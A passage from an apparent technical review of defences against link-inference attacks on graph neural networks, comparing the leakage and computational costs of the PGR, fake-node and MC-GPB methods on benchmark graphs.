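| Cornell | 0.316 | 0.213 | 0.684 | 0.787 |

*Attacks on a GCN's predictions. The first two columns of figures are from Zhou and colleagues, and the others follow from them.*

The defence worked well on the air routes and had almost no effect on Cora. On Texas and Cornell, it made the links easier to infer for anyone who knew that linked pages tend to differ, so the published reductions of 43 and 33 per cent are increases in leakage.

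Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties address only similarity-based attacks and come with no formal guarantee. The trained model still needs the real graph to make predictions, so an influence-based attacker might trace changes along the real links much as before.

They also prove that some leakage is unavoidable. If the links help to predict labels beyond what the features reveal, any internal representation that keeps all of this help must contain at least that much information about the links. This holds whether linked nodes tend to be alike or different. It explains why copied labels remain a problem for PGR. A defence can remove details about the links that aren't needed to predict the labels, but if it removes more, the model must lose some of the predictive help the links gave.

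### What retraining costs

The three studies don't report comparable running times, but their procedures show where the work lies.

| Defence | Training required | Pairs of nodes compared |
|---|---|---|
| PGR | One run on the real graph, then one round for each synthetic link | All pairs, in every round |
| Fake nodes | Ten rounds of 250 passes, plus one simulated attacker | Linked pairs and an equal sample of unlinked ones |
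| MC-GPB | One run with extra penalties | All pairs, at every layer in every pass |

PGR probably takes the most computation. The Citeseer substitute graph has 1,420 links and takes 1,420 rounds to build, each scoring 5.5 million pairs. On Emory, a substitute with 3 per cent of the original number of links was enough for similar accuracy, but building it still takes about 12,750 rounds over 13 million pairs.

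The fake-node method makes about 2,500 passes in total, compared with 200 for ordinary training in the same study. It should scale best to large sparse graphs because it never compares every pair of nodes. For a graph with a million nodes, a full table of pairs would have a trillion entries and take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Fu and colleagues suggest splitting very large graphs into parts and building a substitute for each.

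The owner also has to consider how often the graph changes. With fake nodes or MC-GPB, the model can use new links immediately, although the defence was tuned without them. With PGR, a new link has no effect on predictions until the owner rebuilds the substitute. If two people later form a link that the substitute already contains, an attacker who recovered the synthetic links would have a real one among them.
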